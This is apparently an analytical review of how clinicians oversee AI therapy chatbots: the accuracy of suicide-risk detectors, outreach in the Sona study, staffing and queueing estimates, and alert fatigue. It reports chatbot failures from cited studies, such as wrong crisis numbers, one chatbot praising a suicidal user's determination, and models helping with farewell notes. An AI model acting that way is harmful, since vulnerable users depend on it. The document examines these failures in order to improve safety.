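The test included only 309 safe conversations, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.7% to 99.8%. At one true case per 1,000, the share of alerts that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 33%. The detector caught all 58 true cases in the test, but with so few cases, it might still miss up to 6% in practice.

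The test was also probably easier than real use because it left out borderline cases, which are harder to judge. The safe group contained only conversations with no sign that would justify an alert, and the suicidal group contained only those with active suicidal thoughts. Mpathic, a company that AI developers pay for advice on high-risk conversations, told Axios that models handled explicit risk fairly well but almost all struggled with subtler signs (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026).

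The frequency of true cases of suicidal thoughts varies greatly between services. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) audited a German chatbot that provides information on Parkinson's disease and confirmed explicit suicidal thoughts in three of 2,035 conversations, or about one in 680. At Supportiv, an anonymous service where people with similar problems talk in small groups, moderators identified suicidal thoughts in 14,401 chats in 2024, or about one in 12.

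Supportiv's detector is less accurate than Sona's was on Sona's test. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026), by current and former Supportiv employees, reports a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90.5%. Because suicidal thoughts are so common in these chats, 46% of the detector's alerts were still correct. With the same accuracy, under 1% of alerts would be correct in a service with one true case per 1,000 conversations.

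Supportiv has a trained human moderator in every chat, so people caught 1,799 cases that the software had missed. But the study used the judgement of moderators who could see the software's alerts as the correct answer, so a case that both missed would count as safe.

These percentages also depend on what counts as a true case, which here means someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Far fewer people attempt suicide. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 17 statistical models for predicting suicide. In most of the models, no more than one in a hundred people identified as high risk died by suicide. An alert is a good reason to ask someone how they are, but it is weak evidence of what they will do.

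Nobody knows how many disclosures Sona's detector missed in actual use. Clinicians found no missed cases, but they searched only the conversations of people who had already marked item 9 or triggered an alert in the chat. In the second phase, this left out the 478 of 650 participants who had triggered no alert.

### Who the Sona clinicians reached

Glasner and colleagues recruited American adults through two websites that match volunteers with studies. Participants in the first phase, in April 2026, had to have a job or health insurance. Those in the second phase, in July, also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

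| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed the ASQ | 22 | 53 |
| People who completed a safety plan | Not reported | 15 |

Of the 284 alerts in the second phase, 234 came from item 9 and 50 from conversations. The figures for that phase cover the 30 days after the first screening, so one person could trigger several alerts.

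Clinicians usually tried to make contact quickly. Their first attempt came after an average of 11.2 minutes in the first phase and 11.5 in the second, and within an hour in every case with a recorded time. But in the second phase, the researchers could calculate this time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. These times also run only to the first attempt, which for most people was not followed by a conversation. On its web page, Pelago gives the 11-minute average from the first phase but doesn't mention that clinicians failed to reach 69% of the people concerned.

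In the second phase, clinicians could also send text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. In the first phase, 56 people who didn't answer the phone got an email instead, and two acknowledged it. The share of people reached rose from 31% in the first phase to 42% in the second, but text messages may not explain most of that rise. The share of alerts that led to contact rose only from 31% to 35%, so much of the improvement could have come from people triggering more than one alert, which gave clinicians another chance to reach them.

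Staff worked around the clock in the second phase, but only five days a week. The service scheduled its questionnaires for those days, and three of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend. But patients could disclose something in conversation on any day, and eight of the 50 conversation alerts (16%) came when no clinician was on regular duty. Glasner and colleagues don't say how long these people waited. The longest recorded wait for any alert was 58 minutes, so either someone responded to the weekend alerts promptly or their waits are missing from the timing data.

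In the first phase, seven of the 22 people who completed the ASQ screened positive, none of them acute. In the second phase, 53 people completed 71 assessments, of which 30 were negative, 40 positive but not acute, and one acute. The protocol called for a fuller assessment after every positive result, but clinicians did only 24, partly because some people declined. They completed 16 safety plans with 15 people, or about one in eleven of those who had triggered an alert.

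The one acute case was a participant who had marked item 9 at the start of the study and hadn't responded to the clinicians' repeated calls, emails and text messages. At the 30-day follow-up they marked it again and didn't answer the phone, but replied to a text. They told the clinician that they were having suicidal thoughts and had made concrete plans, then declined the fuller assessment and the safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact and called the county's mental health crisis service, which sent police to the person's home. The participant denied any intention to act, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service followed up later.

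For that month, the records would have shown the participant as someone the team had tried and failed to contact. A routine questionnaire revealed the danger, but it could easily have come too late. Across both phases, one of the 75 people who completed the ASQ was an acute case. At the same rate, about two of the 155 people whom clinicians never reached would also have been acutely suicidal. Because this estimate rests on one case, the number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to eleven. People who avoid calls may also be at higher or lower risk than those who answer.

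Of the 155 people clinicians couldn't reach, 103 talked to Sona again after their first alert, and together they had 990 more conversations with it. Glasner and colleagues rightly warn that using the app doesn't mean someone is safe, but the service still had a way to communicate with these people. It could have used the chat to ask when to call or whether they would rather text. The researchers suggest that future studies try prompts or screening questions from the chatbot for people who don't respond.

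The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any of this prevented harm. Of the 133 people in the second phase who marked item 9 at the start, 83 completed the questionnaire a month later and 50 did not. Of those 83, 38 marked item 9 again. Some people would have improved without a call.

### Tools that give a phone number instead

Most tools respond to suicidal messages by displaying a crisis line, and some don't do even that reliably. In 2025, Polish researchers published a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them designed for mental health. They sent each chatbot a series of messages that began with low mood and ended with an imminent overdose, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. They checked whether the chatbot gave the correct emergency number, recommended professional help and was clear about its limits.

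Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that none of the 29 chatbots tested responded adequately; 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave a phone number for another country. One chatbot answered a message hinting at suicide by praising the user's determination.

Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations that the non-profit Transluce simulated between AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide openly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

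Glasner and colleagues cite the Polish test to argue that reaching some people is better than what other tools offer. They may well be right, but the Polish researchers judged what each chatbot wrote, not whether anyone reached its users, as Sona's clinicians try to do. A chatbot could have passed their test even if no human ever contacted its users.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, randomly assigned 160 adults to use a generative or a scripted version of Woebot for two weeks. They excluded anyone with a suicide plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year. If a classifier detected clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of harm, the software withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. This threshold is much higher than Sona's, because a wish to be dead without intent to act would not meet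 it.

After the trial, staff reviewed all 2,207 generated responses and found that none broke the rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. They did find four undesirable replies. In one, Woebot told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much can mean having a good time and making memories. The results suggest that violations occur in fewer than about 1 in 700 responses, though every author worked for Woebot Health. The review covered only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how many suicidal messages the classifier missed.

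Alison Darcy describes Woebot's approach in her reply to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Woebot told users repeatedly that it was not a crisis service and that no human was reading their messages as they wrote. A committee chaired by an outside physician reviewed safety events afterwards. Darcy writes that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Elbarbary and colleagues give the 2022 US suicide rate as 14.2 per 100,000. At that rate, about 210 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year, whatever app they used. Many people used Woebot only briefly, but a company that doesn't contact its users will rarely hear of such deaths.

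In the audit of live conversations with Ash, the usual detector caught about 85% of the risky conversations that the audit model had found, assuming that every conversation they both flagged was genuinely risky. The chatbot gave crisis resources in all but three of the cases the detector missed. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The detector couldn't interpret the code, but the chatbot had retained its meaning and offered help.

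Two safeguards that work differently can do much better than one. But the audit counts a case as handled once crisis resources appear on the screen, whether or not the user contacts anyone.

The Parkinson's chatbot had instructions to direct suicidal users to emergency services. In two of the three conversations involving suicidal thoughts, it gave emergency contacts but otherwise didn't follow its protocol properly. In the third, a person recently diagnosed with Parkinson's disclosed suicidal thoughts and got no crisis contacts. The software that checked conversations ran only once, after the 129-day study ended, so these failures went unnoticed until then. Lange and colleagues could still correct the chatbot, but they couldn't find the person because the service is anonymous.

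More frequent reviews would shorten the delay. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, a study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week to look for missed risks and poor responses. If the software missed a disclosure, several days might still have passed before a researcher read it, and the study didn't measure how often the software's detection was wrong.

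### Who should get the alert

A service can alert the patient's own therapist, as Grow Therapy does when it pauses a chat. The therapist knows whether suicidal thoughts are new for this patient, and the patient is more likely to answer a call from a familiar number. This approach could work for many people. Of those Sona's clinicians reached, 72% in the first phase and at least 60% in the second were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues think that involving the existing provider, if safe, may often be better than calling emergency services.

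A therapist may be asleep, on holiday or with another patient when an alert arrives, so a service that relies on therapists alone needs a rule for how long to wait before someone else takes over. Independent tools like Sona also need the therapist's contact details and the patient's permission to use them, ideally before anything goes wrong.

A central team can respond within minutes at any hour if the company pays for night and weekend shifts, but its clinicians are strangers to the patients. Most people in the Sona study didn't answer when called, and one who did was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller.

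Supportiv's moderators avoid the problem of unanswered calls because they are already in the chat. When the software flagged someone who turned out to have active suicidal thoughts, the moderator asked about those thoughts an average of about 71 seconds later. An average of about four minutes after their last question, moderators sent people at high risk to a page with links to crisis lines and emergency services. But the service collects no names or phone numbers, so moderators can't call people who leave.

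Crisis lines are the cheapest option for the service and can be open day and night. They also let patients decide whether to call, when, and what to say. But someone in despair has to make the call, and the tool's clinicians usually won't know whether they did. Displaying a crisis line's number is a sensible minimum for every alert, as long as the line works where the patient lives. It is a poor substitute for contacting the patient when the service has said that clinicians are supervising.

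Emergency services can physically reach someone who doesn't answer the phone, and they were the only people to see the acutely suicidal participant in the Sona study. Clinicians need to know where the patient is before sending them. Sending them without good reason can frighten patients, override their wishes and make them less willing to speak openly again. Sona's team contacted emergency or crisis services over one of its 365 alerts, and nobody went to hospital as a result.

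These routes work best together. A central team can make the first call and bring in the therapist as soon as possible, and emergency services can respond when someone is in immediate danger. Glasner and colleagues propose having patients complete the ASQ in the app. Clinicians would call acute cases immediately, while others would get help with safety planning and, where possible, contact with their existing provider. This would greatly reduce the number of calls, but nobody has yet tested whether people answer the ASQ as honestly in a chatbot as they do with a clinician.

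It would also rely more on the answers to a few questions. The participant with concrete plans told the clinician about them by text but, when police arrived, denied any intention to act on them.

### Whether the prospect of a call discourages disclosure

People may say less if they expect a stranger to phone. Lange and colleagues reconsidered user anonymity after their chatbot failed the suicidal user, but decided to keep it because people find it easier to disclose stigmatised problems anonymously, even though anonymity rules out any attempt to reach them.

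Sona, by contrast, told participants before the screening that a clinician might contact them if they reported safety concerns. In the first phase, 13% marked item 9, which shows that many people will disclose suicidal thoughts despite the notice. It doesn't show how many held back, because everyone received the same notice. Anyone who did hold back would be counted as not having suicidal thoughts, and reading their conversations might not reveal the mistake.

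Of the 22 people in the first phase who marked item 9 and then completed the ASQ, 15 answered no to all four questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Item 9 may have picked up thoughts too mild or vague to count on the ASQ. Some of the 15 may also have told the caller less than they had reported on the questionnaire, perhaps because they wanted the call to end. Glasner and colleagues suspect that some of those who never answered the calls were avoiding contact.

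The seven interviewees mostly spoke well of the calls. Several found it reassuring that a human was there, and one respected the app more after realising that someone was monitoring it. But the researchers interviewed only people who had triggered an alert, and the views they report come from people a clinician had contacted. This would leave out anyone who had stopped confiding in Sona or who ignored the calls.

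Several patients were surprised by the call, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, stating plainly that a clinician might phone. Another wanted to know how soon to expect the call. Clearer warnings would make consent more meaningful and might persuade more people to answer, but they could also lead more people to hide suicidal thoughts. A trial could test this by randomly varying the warning and comparing how many people disclose suicidal thoughts and how many answer the call.

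A service can also avoid these alerts by not asking patients about suicidal thoughts. Glasner writes that when Pelago began offering addiction treatment online, most digital health companies used the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without item 9, because they feared liability for the answers. Such a company would record fewer alerts and unanswered calls than Pelago, but would know less about which of its patients were suicidal.

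## How many conversations one clinician can oversee

No study appears to have established how many AI therapy conversations one clinician can safely oversee. ASPPB allows a psychologist to supervise at most three full-time trainees, but nobody has set a comparable limit for chatbots. Scult and colleagues don't say how many clinicians Grow Therapy employs to review its coaching tool's conversations. Glasner and colleagues call the clinical capacity needed for services like Sona "poorly understood".

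One can still estimate how many clinician hours a given supervision arrangement requires. If the service's clinicians don't have that many hours, it can't be supervising the way it describes. Even with enough time, clinicians can miss things in the conversations they read, so the supervision may still be poor.

### Reading time and alert time

Clinicians who oversee a chatbot mainly read conversations and respond to alerts, so a simple formula covers most of the work:

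Daily clinician time = N × (share read × minutes per reading + alerts per conversation × minutes per alert)

N, the number of conversations a day, is about 1,160, based on Grow Therapy's 352,649 conversations over ten months. The other values in the table are assumptions because the company hasn't published them. Five minutes is a short time to read a conversation and record a judgement. The 45 minutes for an alert would cover reading the transcript, trying to reach the patient, talking with them if they answer, and writing notes.

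| Assumptions, at 1,160 conversations a day | Reading | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, ignoring alerts | 97 hours | – | 97 hours |
| Read 2%; alerts on 0.5%, 45 minutes each | 1.9 hours | 4.4 hours | 6.3 hours |
| The same, but 15 minutes per alert | 1.9 hours | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| The same, but 90 minutes per alert | 1.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 10.6 hours |
| Read 2%; alerts on 2%, 45 minutes each | 1.9 hours | 17.4 hours | 19.3 hours |
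| Read 10%; alerts on 0.5%, 45 minutes each | 9.7 hours | 4.4 hours | 14.0 hours |

Reading every conversation would take at least twelve people working eight hours a day, every day, without breaks. Therabot's staff could read everything because only about 100 people used the chatbot. If clinicians read only a sample, handling alerts can easily take more time than reading. For example, if 0.5% of conversations trigger alerts and each alert takes 45 minutes, reading takes more time only when clinicians read more than 4.5% of all conversations.

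The alert rate depends heavily on the detector. On its test, Sona's detector wrongly flagged about 0.65% of safe conversations, which at Grow's volume would mean seven or eight false alerts a day. Supportiv's wrongly flagged 9.5%, which would mean about 110 a day at the same volume. Dismissing those would take a clinician about nine hours, even at five minutes each.

Reading speed also varies more than a single figure suggests. Hospitals that monitor heart implants remotely can estimate their workload in much the same way. *Implantable cardiac monitors* reports that 100 patients produced 40 recordings a day and that reviewers read an average of 105 an hour, so a day's recordings took 23 minutes. But the rate ranged from 27 to 150 an hour between hospitals. The two slowest reviewers were the only physicians, though two are too few to show that physicians are generally slower. Heart recordings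 are also much more uniform than therapy conversations, so a service should time its own clinicians before relying on a five-minute average.

### From 650 users to 100,000

The Sona study makes it possible to estimate the workload from the number of users. In its second phase, 650 people's conversations generated 50 alerts in 30 days. At that rate, 100,000 users would generate about 256 alerts a day. Responding to them would take 192 hours a day at 45 minutes each, not counting Sona's questionnaire alerts, which were more than four times as common.

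Ordinary users might well generate fewer alerts, because the researchers recruited people with symptoms for this phase to get enough disclosures to test the detector. At the start, 20.5% of these participants marked item 9 of the PHQ-9, compared with 13% in the first phase. People who sign up for a study may also use an app differently from people who look for help on their own.

Other features of the study could have made the rate too low. Nearly all participants in the second phase had jobs, and employed people have a lower risk of suicide. Some people may also have chosen not to disclose because a clinician might call them. Even if the true rate were a tenth of Sona's, 100,000 users would still generate about 26 alerts a day, or 19 hours of work.

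The rate can also change once people learn that an alert gets them seen sooner. *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation* (Chiang, Law and Yip, 2024) describes Open Up, a 24-hour text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. For about a year, a simple chatbot asked users about their risk so that counsellors could see the most urgent cases first. It rated 30% of cases as high risk or in crisis, whereas counsellors who screened users themselves put 1% in those groups. Spot checks found that some users were exaggerating their risk to jump the queue, and the service suspended the chatbot.

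### Why averages mislead

Alerts arrive unevenly. At Open Up, 13 to 16 people an hour asked for a chat in the late evening, roughly twice the 24-hour average. Demand was lowest between 5 and 9 a.m. Some users also sent several requests in quick succession when they were anxious. Similarly, some people triggered several of Sona's alerts.

Even without such clusters, chance alone will sometimes bring two alerts at once. Queueing theory shows how long people then wait. For one clinician who handles alerts in order, with alerts arriving at random and varying in length in the way the simplest model assumes, the formula is:

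Average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average minutes per alert

The busy share is the proportion of the clinician's time that alerts take up.

| Share of time spent on alerts | Average wait at 45 minutes per alert |
|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 95% | 14 hours 15 minutes |

Increasing the time a clinician is busy from 80% to 90% would more than double the wait, so a manager might overestimate how much more work the clinician can take on.

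Larger teams cope better, because an alert waits only if everyone is busy. The 192 hours of daily work for 100,000 users would just exceed what eight clinicians on duty around the clock could do, so their backlog would grow indefinitely. The average wait would be about 30 minutes with nine on duty, nine minutes with ten, and under two minutes with twelve. These figures assume a constant rate of alerts. If alerts doubled in the evening, ten clinicians would face enough work for sixteen, and each hour of the peak would add about six hours of work to the backlog.

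Waits also grow when a few cases take much longer than the rest. Suppose nine alerts in ten take 20 minutes, because the patient doesn't answer or is plainly safe, and the tenth takes four and a half hours. The average is still 45 minutes, but with a single clinician who is busy 80% of the time, people would wait more than five and a half hours instead of three. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a similar effect in offices, where an AI tool can reduce the average human time per task and still make everyone wait longer, because the occasional failure takes so long to fix. The paper also shows that when a queue is long, reviewers may have good reason to check each item less carefully, since every extra minute delays all the other work. In a therapy service, reading a sample is therefore likely to be the first task clinicians cut back on when there are many alerts that day.

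*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, classifies escalation to a human as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. When no operator can respond in time, the framework requires the system to refuse the action. That rule is sensible for a software agent about to make a payment, but a therapy service has no equally safe default, because pausing the chat could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

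### One seat, five people

In the 6.3-hour example, overseeing all of Grow's conversations would take less than one clinician's working day, but the 5.8 alerts would arrive at any time of day or night. If the clinician worked a single eight-hour shift, someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts just after it ended would wait 16 hours for the next one.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one clinician on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, illness, training and handovers raise this to about five. These five would spend only 18% of their time on duty responding to alerts, but nearly one alert in five would still arrive while the clinician was dealing with another. Those patients would wait an average of 55 minutes. The free time is needed because a fast response depends on someone being available.

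Real services have broadly similar rosters. Matthews, Holliday and colleagues (2026) surveyed the centres that answer 988, the US national crisis line, in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. On average, the centres had 34 counsellors on staff and nine on a typical shift, or just under four on staff for each one on shift. This may not be enough, since 71% of the leaders who answered the question said their centre was understaffed.

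If each seat needs five people, the ten seats for 100,000 Sona-like users would require about 50 full-time clinicians, or one for every 2,000 users. With a tenth as many alerts, two seats would keep the average wait at about nine minutes, so ten clinicians would be enough. Cutting alerts by 90% would cut staff by only 80%, because a smaller team needs proportionately more slack. Small services pay the most per user for fast responses, so they might do better to share a night team.

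Grow avoids much of this cost by notifying the client's own therapist. More than 12,500 of its clinicians have a client who uses the tool, so at 5.8 alerts a day, each would receive one about every six years. At that rate, few would get any practice in responding, and the service would still need a backup.

### Crisis lines

Crisis chat is the closest comparison for clinicians who respond to alerts, because counsellors there also talk by text with people who may be suicidal. Chiang and colleagues simulated different staffing plans for the crisis chat service Open Up and judged that the best one had 24 counsellors spread over four shifts, who together could hold 56 chats, or about 2.3 each. Chats lasted an average of 50 minutes with low-risk users and 92 minutes with users at high risk or in crisis.

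The figure of 2.3 comes from what the service expected counsellors to handle, and the researchers didn't test whether a lower number would have been safer. Handling several conversations at once may also save less time than the figure suggests, since text conversations may go more slowly when a counsellor has two crises open, according to a 2023 survey report from CrisisCrowd. Still, planning for a clinician to handle more than two or three such conversations at a time would be hard to justify. But when there are too few counsellors, some people leave before reaching one. Over about two years, 43,506 of the 103,585 people who accepted Open Up's terms left before a counsellor took their case.

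A supervisor who doesn't write the replies can cover many more conversations. The American service Crisis Text Line says that mental health professionals supervise its trained volunteers live as they answer messages (Crisis Text Line, 2026). Its chief executive says in *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)* that one clinician oversees 20 volunteers and that this works because the conversations are in text. If each volunteer had two chats open, the clinician would be responsible for 40.

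This arrangement resembles on-the-loop oversight of a chatbot, but the volunteers make it easier because they can recognise when a conversation is going badly, ask for help, and keep talking to the person until help comes. A clinician watching 40 chatbot conversations would depend on software to detect the problem. The ratio comes from the organisation's own account of how it works, which gives no results for other ratios.

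### Remote intensive care and heart monitoring

Some hospitals have nurses and doctors who watch intensive care patients from a distant office. *Operation analysis of the tele-critical care service demonstrates value delivery* (Laudanski, Huffenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes one such team at the University of Pennsylvania. Each shift, three or four nurses covered 295 beds, about 74 to 98 per nurse, and a doctor joined them at night. The researchers estimated that a nurse or doctor could deal with about 36 problems in a 12-hour shift, at around 16 minutes each.

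At 16 minutes each, 36 problems would fill 80% of the shift, enough to cause long waits if each clinician worked alone. The estimate is also based on how long tasks took, not on how many tasks people completed. The doctors logged roughly 2,300 interactions in 13 months, or about six a night. Laudanski and colleagues describe other capacity estimates in the field as based on opinion, and theirs is an improvement mainly because they measured how long tasks took.

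In a Japanese tele-ICU service, each remote nurse is responsible for up to 50 patients. Kikuyama, Ohbe and colleagues (2026) found in *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* that hospital mortality fell by 2.6 percentage points when the service started, but then trended upward. This before-and-after study didn't vary the number of patients per nurse, so it can't show that 50 is safe. Even bedside staffing ratios often have little basis in safety research. Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch (2026) note in *The intensive care unit balancing act* that the number of patients per intensive care doctor depends mainly on how many beds the unit has.

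The evidence is better for people who watch heart rhythms on banks of screens. According to *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, one watcher may have 16 to 72 patients. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a study in which watchers with more than 40 patients were significantly slower to identify serious arrhythmias. The 40-patient figure is the only one of these limits based on observing when performance gets worse.

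A clinician following live therapy chatbot conversations could probably manage far fewer than 40. A trained person can recognise a dangerous heart rhythm in seconds, but a conversation may look harmless until someone reads back several pages. Hospital patients also have a nurse nearby who can check on them within a minute or two, while a chatbot user may be alone at home and not answer the phone.

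### Robots per operator

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can control "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich and gives this formula:

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to spend on it. A robot that can run for 35 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention has a fan-out of eight.

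Measurements of fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage at once, vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early studies in which the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites work in which operators commanded eight to twelve. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could make its own plans and 1.66 for one that couldn't.

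For a chatbot, the formula gives a much larger number. If conversations last 20 minutes and one in 200 produces an alert that takes a clinician 45 minutes to handle, there is an average of one alert per 4,000 minutes of conversation, and one clinician could in theory cover about 90 conversations at once. But that would leave the clinician no free time, and the queue of alerts would grow without limit.

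The formula also relies on knowing roughly how long a robot can be left alone. A chatbot might talk to someone for weeks without trouble and then need a clinician within minutes, and the software may not be able to detect any sign of this. Fan-out still helps show what a service can improve. The service can make the tool need help less often, or shorten each intervention, for instance by giving the clinician a good summary and the patient's preferred contact method.

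*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a similar problem, in which several AI agents share one person who can answer at most one question at a time. If an agent asks a question it could have settled itself, it may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Likewise, a false alert about one patient may delay a clinician's response to another patient who needs help, so the right threshold for an alert depends partly on how many clinicians are on duty.

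### A different ratio for each duty

Suppose a clinician has six hours a day for this work after breaks, meetings and notes. If clinicians must read every conversation, and each takes five minutes, one clinician can read 72 a day. Grow's volume would then require about 16 clinicians on duty every day, including weekends.

If the duty is to respond to alerts, a clinician can handle eight in six hours. At one alert per 200 conversations, that covers 1,600 conversations a day. A service that wants fast responses must plan for fewer conversations per clinician and needs about five people to fill each seat. For this duty, the number of conversations matters less than how often they produce alerts, how long each alert takes and how quickly someone must respond.

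If the clinician's duty is to audit the tool, the number of conversations hardly matters. One clinician can read a random sample of 300 in 25 hours, or a little over four working days. The sample gives the same upper limit on the tool's failure rate whether the service held 10,000 conversations that month or ten million.

A company could therefore truthfully say that one clinician oversees 10,000 conversations a day, if it means that the clinician audits them. That clinician could read fewer than one in a hundred of them. At one alert per 200 conversations, responding to that day's alerts would take more than 37 hours.

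## Alert fatigue: what happens when most alerts are unimportant

A service with enough clinicians to answer every alert can still miss people in danger, because clinicians who see mostly unimportant alerts may stop examining them properly. Hospital researchers often blame this effect, called alert fatigue, when doctors ignore warnings on their screens, but they rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts sent to physicians. Only one included a measure of alert fatigue, which was a count of the alerts.

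### Too many alerts, or too many false ones

Alert fatigue has two main causes, overload and learned distrust. A clinician with only an hour to review twelve alerts will skim them, even if all twelve are real. Clinicians who have time to read every alert carefully may still skim them if the last fifty of that kind were false.

Hiring more clinicians relieves overload but does little about distrust, since each of them still sees the same proportion of false alerts. People tend to respond to a signal about as often as it has proved true, which psychologists call probability matching. In the earlier example of a service with one true case per 1,000 conversations, about 13% of alerts were true. A clinician who matched that rate would follow up about one alert in eight and would miss most of the true cases unless they could tell which alerts were real.

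Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, tests and similar care, and accepted about one in five. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference.

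Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand. They found little sign that clinicians got used to an alert over time. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination lost its effect after an early peak, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere. But they cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

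Ancker and colleagues suggest sending fewer repeat alerts, which makes sense for vaccine reminders but would be risky for alerts about suicidal thoughts. In the second phase of the Sona study, at least 112 of the 284 alerts concerned someone who had already triggered one. The clinicians found only one acutely suicidal person, and they found that person through one of these repeat alerts.

### How fatigue shows in the records

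A service's records can help separate overload from distrust. The table shows the patterns one would expect from each.

| Record | Overload | Learned distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts dismissed | Rises on busy shifts, for all kinds of alert | Rises over weeks, mainly for the kinds that are usually false |
| Time until someone opens the alert | Long when many alerts are waiting | Long even when few are waiting |
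| Notes | Brief or missing at busy times | The same sentence for patient after patient |
| Closing | A backlog closed together at the end of a shift | Alerts of one kind closed seconds apart, with no transcript opened |

Each of these signs can mislead. A high dismissal rate may mean only that the alerts were poor and the clinicians were right to dismiss them. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately, and looking for a lasting fall from baseline. In a therapy service, a second clinician could judge what was appropriate by re-reading a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first clinician's decision.

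Written reasons for overriding alerts are often uninformative. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and the records contained no reason for 37.7%. Even an accepted alert may not have changed anything. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes many doctors who dropped a prescription after a warning and later entered it again. A complete set of notes, like the one Sona's clinicians kept, doesn't show how carefully anyone read each case.

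Clinicians may report no alert fatigue even when the alerts are ineffective. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the alerts in the records system because they were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

### Overridden medication alerts

Most of the evidence concerns warnings that two drugs may interact. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%, and override rates remained high even after adjustments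 that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

A doctor may override an alert because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, so these figures don't mean that doctors miss four out of five dangers. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, reviewers considered anywhere from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate, a range too wide to support any general estimate. Only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients. In the Saudi hospitals, the alerts that doctors most often overrode wrongly were about drug allergies, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock.

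Clinicians may be more patient with alerts about serious dangers, but high stakes don't always keep staff attentive. One clinician interviewed at a Boston hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* considered false positives tolerable when the problem was serious. Another often disagreed with the sepsis warning and couldn't recall it ever revealing a new case. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and others switched them off.

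### The Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how much the form of a suicide risk alert matters. The trial ran for six months in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics treat some illnesses that raise the risk of suicide, but they did not screen every patient for it.

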